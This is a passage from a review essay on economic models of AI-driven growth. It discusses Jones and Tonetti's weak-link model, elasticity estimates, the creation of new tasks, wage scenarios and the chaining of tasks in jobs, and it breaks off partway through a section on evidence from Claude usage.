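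They then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. The already automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvement in them would have added very little. In individual industries, where the freeze starts in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. A forecast that lets machines improve but fixes the set of tasks they do would have missed most of this growth.

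### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and workers a little. Better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. One version continues the pattern of the private business sector. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

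If AI continues past patterns, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as computers did, growth exceeds 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. These dates are too early because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. If all machines began improving this way in 2026, the same path would reach nearly 10 percent growth around 2046.

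All these figures come from the March 29, 2026 draft, and they are still changing. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti projected income 19 percent above trend by 2060. In slides from May, Jones showed slightly faster growth if AI continues past patterns. He showed much faster growth, 13 percent by 2040, in the computer version, now called "Moore's Law everywhere". By July the paper used a sigma of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post. Lowering sigma alone would have slowed growth, so other inputs must have changed.

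Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a measure of increasing returns called Φ (phi):

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right)$$

The fraction in front is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti set it at one-third, because ideas are getting harder to find. The part in parentheses is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. It adds the effect of ideas on workers (θ with subscript ℓ, set at 0.5) to their effect on machines (θ with subscript k, 4.13 for private business and 9.96 for computers), with the latter multiplied by the ratio of capital's income to labor's. Φ therefore measures the effect of one pass around the loop from output to research and back to output.

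Private business has a Φ of 0.95, so each round of the feedback is a little weaker than the last, and growth settles at Φn ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, even though AI only continues past trends. Growth approaches that rate so slowly that it reaches just 2.5 percent by 2075. The 19 percent figure is very sensitive to Φ because 1 − Φ is close to zero. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent.

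For computers, Φ is 2.06, so each round is stronger than the last and growth explodes. Under a simplified formula, the explosion comes a little over 22 years after the start. In the full simulation it takes almost 40 years, because machines must first take over the weak links.

The last few percent of tasks decide how each simulation ends. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases:

- People always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth accelerates for a while and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.
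- Machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes.
- The human fraction shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, and capital's share of income stays near 37 percent. This is the baseline, to which the values of Φ apply.

We can't distinguish these cases using past data. If AI continues past patterns, which case is correct hardly matters this century, because income follows almost the same path in all three for about 75 years. In the computer version, the paths separate within 40 years.

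### The evidence for a low elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their sigma of 0.3 on studies of a different elasticity, the one between capital and labor as a whole. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed these studies and found an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5.

Each of these estimates is an upper bound on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When wages rise, the economy shifts toward tasks that machines already do, by an amount that depends on sigma, and firms also automate more tasks. Both responses increase the use of capital relative to labor, so the measured elasticity should be at least as large as sigma.

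An upper bound on sigma rules out higher values but doesn't determine which lower value is correct. If the average of 0.3 is correct, sigma is probably below 0.3, so the later change to 0.2 fits the authors' argument. If Oberfield and Raval are correct, sigma could be as high as 0.7, and at that value free cognitive work would add about 158 percent to GDP. The studies also compare tasks that machines did in the past with tasks that people did, whereas the forecast requires the elasticity between cognitive and physical work. The CES formula treats these two elasticities as equal by assumption.

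Jones and Tonetti also cite evidence from computers. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If sigma were above one, the accompanying fall in the price of computing should have raised that share.

This is good evidence that sigma is below one, but weak evidence for 0.3. Suppose computing had become only ten times cheaper relative to everything else since 2000, and computers had kept doing the same tasks. At a sigma of 0.3, their share would have fallen below 1 percent, whereas the actual decline would fit a sigma of about 0.84. But computers did take on many new tasks, which will have held their share up, as probably happened in the late 1990s, when it rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent. Without a separate measure of how many tasks they took on, the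 series is compatible with quite a wide range of elasticities.

### Extreme price changes

All of this evidence comes from changes much smaller than the one free cognitive work would bring. Economists assume a constant sigma mainly because it is convenient. In 2025, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI tried to use a larger change, the sudden move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. He classified 34 percent of tasks as doable remotely and estimated an elasticity of about 12 between remote and in-person work. He calculated that if AI multiplied the supply of remote labor by a thousand, output would rise by a factor of about 300 with an elasticity of 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, his pessimistic value, it would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on whether workers could change tasks.

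The high estimate is hard to believe. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest ones to move, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Government stimulus also supported output at the time. An accountant who starts working from home does the same accounting as before, so the move to remote work is little evidence of whether extra accounting can replace nursing or construction.

A larger problem, which better data would not solve, is that an elasticity for the whole economy can be very high now and still hide a bottleneck. In a hypothetical economy with two industries, law firms need three hours of remote work and one hour of in-person work per unit of output, while restaurants need one remote hour and three in-person hours. Neither can change its proportions, but customers are equally happy with a unit of either. The economy starts with 400 hours of each kind of work, which is enough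 for 100 units of legal services and 100 units of meals.

If remote work increases by 10 percent, to 440 hours, the economy shifts toward law firms and produces 115 units of legal services and 95 of meals. Total output rises from 200 to 210. Each extra remote hour adds as much as an extra in-person hour would, so an economist who studied changes of this size would conclude that the two are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity of substitution. Output keeps rising at the same rate until remote work has tripled, when the restaurants have closed, the law firms employ all 400 in-person hours, and output is 400 units. More remote work then adds nothing, so an AI that supplied a thousand times the original amount would only double output.

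The high elasticity came from customers switching between industries, and it disappeared once they could switch no further. Real economies have many layers of substitution. In the main calibration of Baqaee and Farhi's model, the elasticity is 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from and 0.5 between an industry's materials and its combined labor and capital, but only 0.001 between different materials. As one input becomes extremely cheap, the least flexible layers matter increasingly. Barnett's pandemic estimate therefore can't rule out bottlenecks, and the elasticity could fall below his 0.5.

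A large change could also make substitution easier. Coey (2025) uses Baumol's example of a slow sector, the string quartet, which needs as many musicians and as many minutes to perform a piece as it did in the eighteenth century. But recordings became a fairly good substitute for most listeners, as Baumol conceded in 1967. An estimate of the demand for live music in 1850 could not have accounted for them. Similarly, if AI became cheap enough relative to human labor, firms would have a reason to redesign products around it, using methods that aren't profitable today. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Existing estimates of sigma are therefore more useful for small price changes than for the large ones in forecasts of explosive growth.

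### The number that matters more

Jones and Tonetti's results depend even more on the automation rate than on sigma. They recalculated their history of the private business sector with two other values of sigma, and then with half of ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate.

| | Sigma 0.1 | Sigma 0.3 | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most (points a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
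| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

Halving the automation rate reduces how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. This is a larger change than either of the other values of sigma produces. Almost all past growth would then come from the baseline. For the software industry, the lower bound falls to −1.0. The paper's central claim, that growth comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, would lose most of its support.

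Sigma and the automation rate are also hard to estimate separately, because the calculation uses them almost only in combination, as the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. A sigma of 0.5 with an automation rate of 1.2 percent therefore fits the historical data about as well as a sigma of 0.3 with a rate of 1.7 percent, but free cognitive work adds 50 percent to GDP in the first case and 19 percent in the second. At a sigma of 0.5 and the full automation rate, the baseline is −0.9 points a year, which would mean that people were steadily getting worse at their tasks or that something else was reducing productivity. This seems unlikely and would count against the higher sigma if the automation rate were reliable.

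Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how widely machines performed particular tasks decades ago. The estimates cover only tasks that existed throughout the period, which keeps the task list fixed. They chose this method over a team of research assistants partly because a team would have had trouble applying the same standard to every industry and year. In the January draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would not remove a systematic error, so comparing the estimates with human judgments for even one industry would be more informative.

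The same sensitivity affects the forecasts. An approximation in the paper gives Φ directly from the history:

$$\Phi\approx\frac{\text{worker growth}+\dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{output growth}}$$

With worker growth of 0.5 percent, a measured automation rate of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent, Φ is just under 1 when sigma is 0.3. Halving the automation rate alone lowers Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth from 19 percent a year to 1.3 percent. At the measured automation rate but with sigma at 0.5, Φ is 1.3, and growth explodes even though AI only continues past trends. The January draft reported returns above the threshold in its main version. It also put the machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector, close to what the March paper finds at a sigma of 0.5, so Jones and Tonetti probably used a higher sigma in that draft. Lowering sigma modestly seems to have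 changed the forecast from eventual explosion to a stable growth rate.

### Critics who expect faster growth

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects its pace of automation, expecting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest version of the simulation. The blogger also expects robots to be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could not show such a change. The blogger's evidence is that AI has been completing increasingly long computer tasks and that robots have learned dexterous work in laboratory demonstrations. The computer tasks are cognitive work, and extending that trend to physical work is a guess. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because their development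 has taken more than twenty years since the 2005 driverless vehicle race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Bayesian Investor also argues that sigma stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. That is true only if machines improve at similar rates in every task. The blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how much an energy shortage reduces output depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy. The blogger's focus on the pace of automation is better supported, since both simulations use the same sigma and faster machine improvement alone raises Φ from 0.95 to 2.06.

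In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written about the January draft, Coey objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, the more a bottleneck costs, the more a firm will pay for research that removes it. This is a fair criticism, and such research would speed up the automation of the tasks that hold back output. However, firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the measured automation rate already includes the effect of their past efforts. Growth would exceed the forecast only if AI made research into bottlenecks more productive, or if bottlenecks became much more expensive.

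Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input alongside people and machines, with a stock that grows through investment in AI. In the equations, though, a digital worker that can do a task alone is just a very productive machine for that task. Adding digital workers would therefore speed up automation where AI is already good and do little for the tasks it can't perform. Coey's point about how people and machines work together would change the model more. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, so better machines never make a person faster at the same task. If a nurse with AI can look after twice as many patients, the weak link becomes more productive without being automated. Output can then grow faster than the model allows at the same sigma. The size of this effect depends on how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep, which data on the automated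 fraction of tasks don't measure.

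## Whether new tasks and new goods appear

Sigma and the automation rate both describe what happens to a given list of tasks. If people keep finding new kinds of work, a forecaster who counts only the tasks that machines take over will overestimate how much work people lose. The standard model of this process is in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 paper *The Race between Man and Machine*.

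### A range that moves at both ends

In their model, tasks lie along a line, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. At any time the economy uses the tasks from N − 1 to N. Machines can do the tasks below some point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I. A new task enters at the top of the range, where people have their greatest advantage, and replaces the oldest task, at the bottom, which machines were doing.

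Suppose the range of tasks runs from 0 to 1, machines do everything up to 0.6, and people do the other 40 percent. Machines then take over another tenth of the range. If no new tasks appear, people do 30 percent. If one new task appears for every task automated, the range shifts to run from 0.1 to 1.1, and people still do 40 percent. If new tasks appear at half that rate, people do 35 percent. When sigma is one, the labor share equals these percentages. The reinstatement ratio, rho (ρ), is the number of new labor tasks for each task automated.

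Acemoglu and Restrepo also model what determines the ratio. Researchers can work on automation or on new tasks, and they choose whichever pays better. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to capital. This makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so research shifts back toward new tasks, and the labor share can stay steady in the long run. But if capital is cheap enough, all research goes into automation, and machines eventually do every task.

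The 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks* estimated how much automation reduced the demand for labor in the United States and how much new tasks raised it. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent, so the two effects nearly canceled out. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only half as much, 0.35 percent.

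These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the changes in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and counted falls as automation and rises as new tasks. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years, their method captures only the net change. If each of the true flows after 1987 was larger by 0.35 points, the ratio of new tasks to automation was two-thirds instead of one half. Anything else that lowers the labor share, such as growing monopoly power, also counts as automation.

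### Counting new jobs

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new work more directly, using the US Census Bureau's index of more than 30,000 job titles. Bureau staff use the index to classify what people write on their census forms. When they keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The Bureau added airplane designers in 1950, mental-health counselors in 1970 and wind turbine technicians in 2010. Autor and his coauthors compared successive editions of the index, leaving out titles that had only been reworded, to build a record of new work from 1940 to 2018.

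"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles introduced after 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. Before 1980, much new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, for workers without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services.

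The 60 percent figure is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If a third of the titles in an occupation are new, the calculation assigns a third of its workers to them. Autor and colleagues checked this against the complete 1940 census and found that occupations with more new titles had more workers, but less than proportionally. The index also rarely drops extinct titles, so it can show how much work appeared but not how much disappeared, and it can't supply a reinstatement ratio.

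Autor and his coauthors also looked for the source of new work, using the text of all US patents from 1920 to 2018. They counted a patent as automation if its text resembled the tasks in an occupation, as an automatic mail-sorting machine matched the work of mail handlers. They counted it as augmentation if its text resembled an occupation's job titles, which describe what the occupation produces, as a method of strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. Augmentation here means making an occupation's output better or more varied, which is broader than making a worker faster. New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common, but automation patents did not predict them. The result held when the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from effect. Demand mattered too, since new work appeared more slowly in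 occupations that lost business to Chinese imports.

This is a difficulty for models that assume a fixed number of new tasks per automated task, as the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues do. In the past, occupations with many automation patents also tended to have many augmentation patents, so a steady ratio could describe the data well even though automation was not producing the new work. If AI sharply increases automation without a matching increase in augmentation, the old ratio will overstate how much new work appears. The evidence does not rule out Acemoglu and Restrepo's feedback, however, because that feedback works through wages across the whole economy and a comparison between occupations would miss it.

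### Broad tasks and tiny ones

Many of the new job titles describe a new specialty within an old activity. People have long cared for fingernails and wired buildings, so whether a nail technician or a solar electrician does a new task depends on how broadly one defines a task.

Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly enough that none of them is new. No task on their list is ever replaced, unlike in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. The list excludes "repair the computer", for example, because computers did not always exist. In the equations, a new procedure for an old task only makes the worker or the machine better at that task, so an invention can raise productivity but can't create new tasks for people.

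Their instructions to ChatGPT follow the same rule. For motor vehicles, every task had to be something that people could in principle do and that carmakers needed both in 1950 and today, such as engine assembly or windshield installation.

Such a list omits work that began after 1950, such as programming welding robots. If people do most of that work, their true share of tasks has fallen more slowly than the measured share. A reinstatement ratio of one half would roughly halve the automation rate, enough to remove nearly all of the machines' lead over people in Jones and Tonetti's results. New tasks that machines did from the start would have the opposite effect, but nobody has measured those, and the patent study could not have done so.

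Adding tasks to the model would not be a simple repair, because among complements an extra task can reduce output. Suppose a firm divides a workforce L evenly among n equally important tasks, and one worker produces one unit of any task. In the CES formula without weights, output is

$$Y=L\,n^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At a sigma of 2 the exponent is 1, so going from two tasks to three raises output by half. Growth works this way in models where new products are substitutes and variety is valuable in itself. At a sigma of 0.5 the exponent is −2, and the same change reduces output to (2/3)², or 44 percent, of its old level. If the firm drafts and checks documents and must now also file them, it has fewer people for each step and a third step that can delay the work.

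A regulator might impose such a task, but no firm would choose it. Firms voluntarily adopt a new task only if it replaces a worse one or makes the product more valuable, and this formula allows for neither. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task replaces an old one, and people are more productive at the new task. Jones and Tonetti tried and set aside a version with new goods, which would have allowed for more valuable products. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that leaving out new tasks does no harm, and it is a reason to model them carefully.

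*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) keeps the list of tasks fixed by dividing work into very small pieces. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform all the tasks people can.) Its "atomistic" tasks are basic functions of the brain, much smaller than the entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The O\*NET entry "teach theories of economics" includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and reading the expressions on students' faces. Writing prompts for AI systems, an apparently new task, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.

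If that is right, a new job gives people lasting work only when it contains at least one step that machines can't do. Almost any new job in the twentieth century contained one, since machines couldn't hold a conversation or recognize a face. The Census counts of new job titles from that century therefore give little reassurance about how many new jobs people would keep once machines can do such things.

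### Whether human work has an upper limit

Korinek and Suh rank their small tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves. The effect on wages depends on how tasks are distributed above that level. If the complexity of human tasks has a maximum, machines reach it on a definite date and wages collapse. If there is no maximum and enough tasks are far above the level machines can handle, wages can rise forever.

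Wages can also collapse while people are still essential. Suppose there are four machines per worker, sigma is 0.5, and a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. The table shows output and wages relative to an economy in which machines can do nothing.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
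| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 |

Automation raises wages up to a point, because it frees people to concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Beyond that point, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. When 80 percent of tasks are automated, each remaining human task has as many workers as each automated task has machines, so one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine. The wage is back at its starting level, although people still do a fifth of all tasks and output is five times as high. With nine machines per worker instead of four, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 3.2 times its starting level. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

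They simulate four cases. The dates for full automation come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum, with many very complex tasks | Rise forever, about as fast as in the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Machines reach the maximum within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
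| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the maximum within 5 years | Collapse |
| Early burst of automation | No maximum, but many tasks fall quickly | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that in the baseline AGI case, the collapse comes before machines can do everything. It comes at 80 percent in the wage table above.

The argument for a maximum task complexity is that the human brain has finite computing power. This is a good argument about what machines could eventually do, but a maximum doesn't by itself determine what happens to wages. Wages can keep rising despite a maximum if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". They eventually collapse even without a maximum if there are too few very complex tasks. How much work machines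 cannot yet do, and how fast they become able to do it, matter more than whether there is a maximum. History offers little evidence about either, because until recently machines did only the simpler tasks, which is consistent with all four scenarios.

### What people will want to buy

In most of these models, output is a single quantity and people always want more of it. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, criticizes this approach in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026). She objects that nearly all economic studies of AI estimate how much it could raise productivity, while few ask what people would use the extra productivity for. She argues that growth comes from meeting unmet needs, and that a technology stops contributing to growth once it has fully met a need.

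One of Coyle's examples is a monastery scribe in 1450, when copying a manuscript took about two years and all of Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within fifty years, printers were making millions of books annually. Printing is now 0.5 percent of the British economy, though the scribe might have expected it to become the main source of growth. Electricity generation is about 2 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, and value to shift toward human relationships and trust.

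A sigma below one also implies a shrinking share, so these examples don't by themselves count against the weak-link models. A small share today also doesn't mean that a technology contributed little, because its success makes the share fall. Coyle's criticism is stronger when applied to the composition of demand. The scribe could not have listed the goods people now buy with the money they save on books. In a model with a fixed set of goods, people can only spend the savings from AI on more of what they already buy. Coyle doesn't estimate how much this matters, and the error could go in either direction. New wants could keep growth going after the old ones are satisfied, or they could shift spending toward services whose productivity hardly improves.

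The economist Alex Imas makes a more specific prediction in an online essay and its comments. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. This sector includes education, care, therapy and hospitality. AI may do much of the routine work in these jobs, but he expects the human part to become their main selling point, for example in a coffee shop. In his experiments, people would pay a smaller premium for a good's exclusivity when AI had helped make it. He also notes that richer households already spend a larger share of their money on goods and services with a human element, even though they could buy mass-produced ones.

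Philip Trammell, coauthor of the survey with Korinek, objects that new goods can draw spending away from human labor. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers and handmade things since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. If a preference for human work grew with income, performers would receive a large share of today's spending. Their share is close to zero, presumably because inventors kept producing other things to buy. Trammell thinks today's billionaires are a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend if they become equally rich, because by then there will be new goods that billionaires can't buy today.

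Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category and that medieval buyers, unlike rich people today, had no automated alternatives to reject. He accepts that labor's share of income may shrink but expects it to remain substantial.

Trammell's point about new goods is persuasive, since the comparison between rich and poor households holds the set of goods fixed. The size of the relational sector is harder to judge. People spend a great deal on care and education, but they might do so only because machines can't yet do the work, as Baumol's cost disease would suggest. It would help to know how much more people would pay for a human teacher or nurse than for an equally good machine. Imas's experiments address a similar question, but an exclusivity premium on particular goods is not enough to forecast national spending. Some of his readers also ask who will pay. If most income goes to a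 few owners, the amount of personal attention they can use limits how many people they will employ to provide it.

### Whether people will do the new work

New tasks support wages only if people do them, and Acemoglu's coauthor Restrepo (2025) argues that in the long run they mostly won't. *We Won't be Missed* models an economy where AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and scientific research are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People can still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, but nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. As computing power grows without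 limit, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Restrepo's list of work is also fixed, but this matters less than it does for Jones and Tonetti because his result also holds for work that nobody has invented yet, provided computers can do it at some finite cost. He applies this even to the human touch. In his view, an AI therapist could make up for not being a person by always being available and knowing its patient perfectly. Imas's evidence bears directly on this claim. If customers want a person however good the machine is, no replacement cost caps the wage, and pay for that work could rise along with incomes.

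The limit also seems far away by Restrepo's own numbers. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers combined. Global computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and another thousandfold since, so at that pace computers would take decades to catch up. The wait could be shorter because better algorithms may do a job with far less computing than a brain uses, and because the computing behind the most advanced AI systems has grown much faster than the world total.

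Until then, the effect of new tasks depends on how long people keep doing them. Suppose that every year new human tasks appear that amount to 1 percent of all work. If machines take 30 years to learn each one, new tasks still done by people will make up about 30 percent of all work at any time. If machines take three years, the share is 3 percent, even though new tasks appear just as fast. Workers would also have to change occupations every few years to stay in the new tasks, and many of those occupations would disappear before enough people held them for the Census Bureau to add a title.

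## Whether jobs are reorganized around AI

Most of the models described so far treat the tasks in a job as independent, so a machine can take over one task without changing how long the worker takes to do the others. Acemoglu's formula, for example, adds up savings task by task and ignores the order in which people work and the time they spend passing work to each other. In such a calculation, two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks gain equally from AI, regardless of how the tasks fit together.

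### Chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models production as steps that workers or AI must complete in a fixed order. Other models call these steps tasks. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings.

A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result. If the result is wrong, the person asks again. When AI succeeds with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so a step that takes t hours to request and check takes t/q hours in all. AI can also do several consecutive steps before anyone checks. The person then checks only the last result, and the attempt succeeds only if AI gets every step right. The expected human time for such a chain is

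$$\frac{t_{\text{last}}}{q_1\,q_2\cdots q_n}$$

A longer chain therefore needs fewer checks but fails more often. In one of their examples, the job has three steps.

| Step | Hours by hand | Hours per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected hours using AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and use AI for step 3, and the job takes 35.4 hours. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the job takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 hours. AI does step 2 even though a person would do it in about half the time, because giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps. A model that treats tasks as independent would assign steps 1 and 2 to people and miss more than half of the possible saving.

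The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The better steps each take 8 hours by hand or 6 hours per AI attempt, with a 70 percent success rate. The others each take 6 hours by hand or 3.5 hours per AI attempt, with a 30 percent success rate. If the two kinds alternate, using AI saves no time and the job takes 28 hours. If the two better steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the job takes 24.2 hours. A forecaster who counts exposed steps would expect the same gain in both cases, and so could overstate what firms gain while AI is reliable only at scattered steps.

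The model probably overstates the benefit of long chains. It assumes that the person checking the last step notices every earlier failure, and that this takes no longer than checking one step. But a mistake in the data can be hard to spot in a well-written report. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining is still worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time, but this doesn't address errors that nobody notices.

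### From two jobs to one

In the short run, firms in the model keep their jobs and wages fixed and decide only which steps to give to AI. In the long run, they also decide which steps make up each job. A worker's hourly wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, even during easy steps. For example, a university pays a professor's wage for the minutes spent wiping the board. Splitting the job would avoid this, but each split adds a hand-off, which takes time because someone has to explain the unfinished work to the next person. Finding and instructing a board wiper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saves.

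The February version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues gives a small example of how AI changes a firm's choice between splitting a two-step job and giving it to one worker. The first step requires a skill of 5 and takes one hour, plus another hour to hand over the result. The second requires a skill of 2 and takes four hours. Without AI, the firm hires two specialists at a cost of 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 18, because a single worker doing both steps would need a skill of 7 for five hours, which would cost 7 × 5 = 35.

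AI succeeds at the second step with probability α, which measures its general quality, and at the harder first step with probability α⁶. Checking either step takes one hour and requires the same skill as doing it by hand. If the firm keeps both jobs and uses AI only for the second step, the cost is 10 + 2/α. If AI does both steps and the less skilled worker checks the final output, the cost is 2/α⁷.

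| AI quality (α) | Cost if the two jobs stay fixed | Cost if the firm can redesign them | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18 | 18 | Two jobs, no AI |
| 0.50 | 14 | 14 | Two jobs, AI does step 2 |
| 0.76 | 12.6 | 12.6 | Two jobs, AI does step 2 |
| 0.78 | 12.6 | 11.4 | One job, AI does both steps |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 4.2 | One job, AI does both steps |
| 1.00 | 12 | 2 | One job, AI does both steps |

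The skilled job disappears as AI quality rises from 0.76 to 0.78. Total working time rises from 3.3 to 5.7 hours, because most attempts at the chain fail and the remaining worker has to keep trying. That worker's time is cheap, so the cost still falls, but only by about a tenth. The large savings come afterward, since the cost of a chain falls quickly as AI becomes more reliable.

A forecaster who kept the two jobs fixed would expect perfect AI to cut costs by a third, whereas redesigning the jobs cuts costs by 89 percent. Extrapolating from past savings would be just as misleading, because raising quality from 0.50 to 0.76 saves only 1.4. The gains from AI progress would therefore seem to be shrinking just before the largest ones arrived. The numbers are invented, so they show that such a jump is possible but not how common it is.

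AI can lead firms to merge jobs, but it can also favor narrower ones by making hand-offs easier, for example by summarizing what the last worker did. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) argues that a small shift in the boundary between two jobs usually saves very little. The envelope theorem applies here too, because firms had already put the boundary in about the right place. Large changes come when the number of jobs changes, or when standard ways of passing on work make it easier to divide.

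Wages are more sensitive to job design than costs are. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts reading scans. The hospital could give radiologists a broad role that combines advising other doctors with monitoring the AI, or it could hire a separate specialist for each task. A skill that earned nothing in the old job might determine the wage in the new one. Gans shows that the error in wage studies that hold jobs fixed has no predictable direction, and that such studies can even show a gain as a loss, or the reverse.

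Job design also affects the production functions economists use to model whole economies. No firm in the chaining model can substitute one step for another, but Demirer and colleagues show that many such firms together can behave like a CES function with an elasticity of substitution below one. This result requires strong assumptions, including that all firms organize work in the same way. The function's weights depend on the chains and jobs firms choose, so a forecaster who models better AI but keeps the weights constant is holding job design fixed, perhaps without realizing it.

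### Evidence from the use of Claude

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-run part of the model with Anthropic's records of which O\*NET tasks people do with its chatbot Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to put the tasks of each of 872 occupations into a plausible order. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had recorded the real order.

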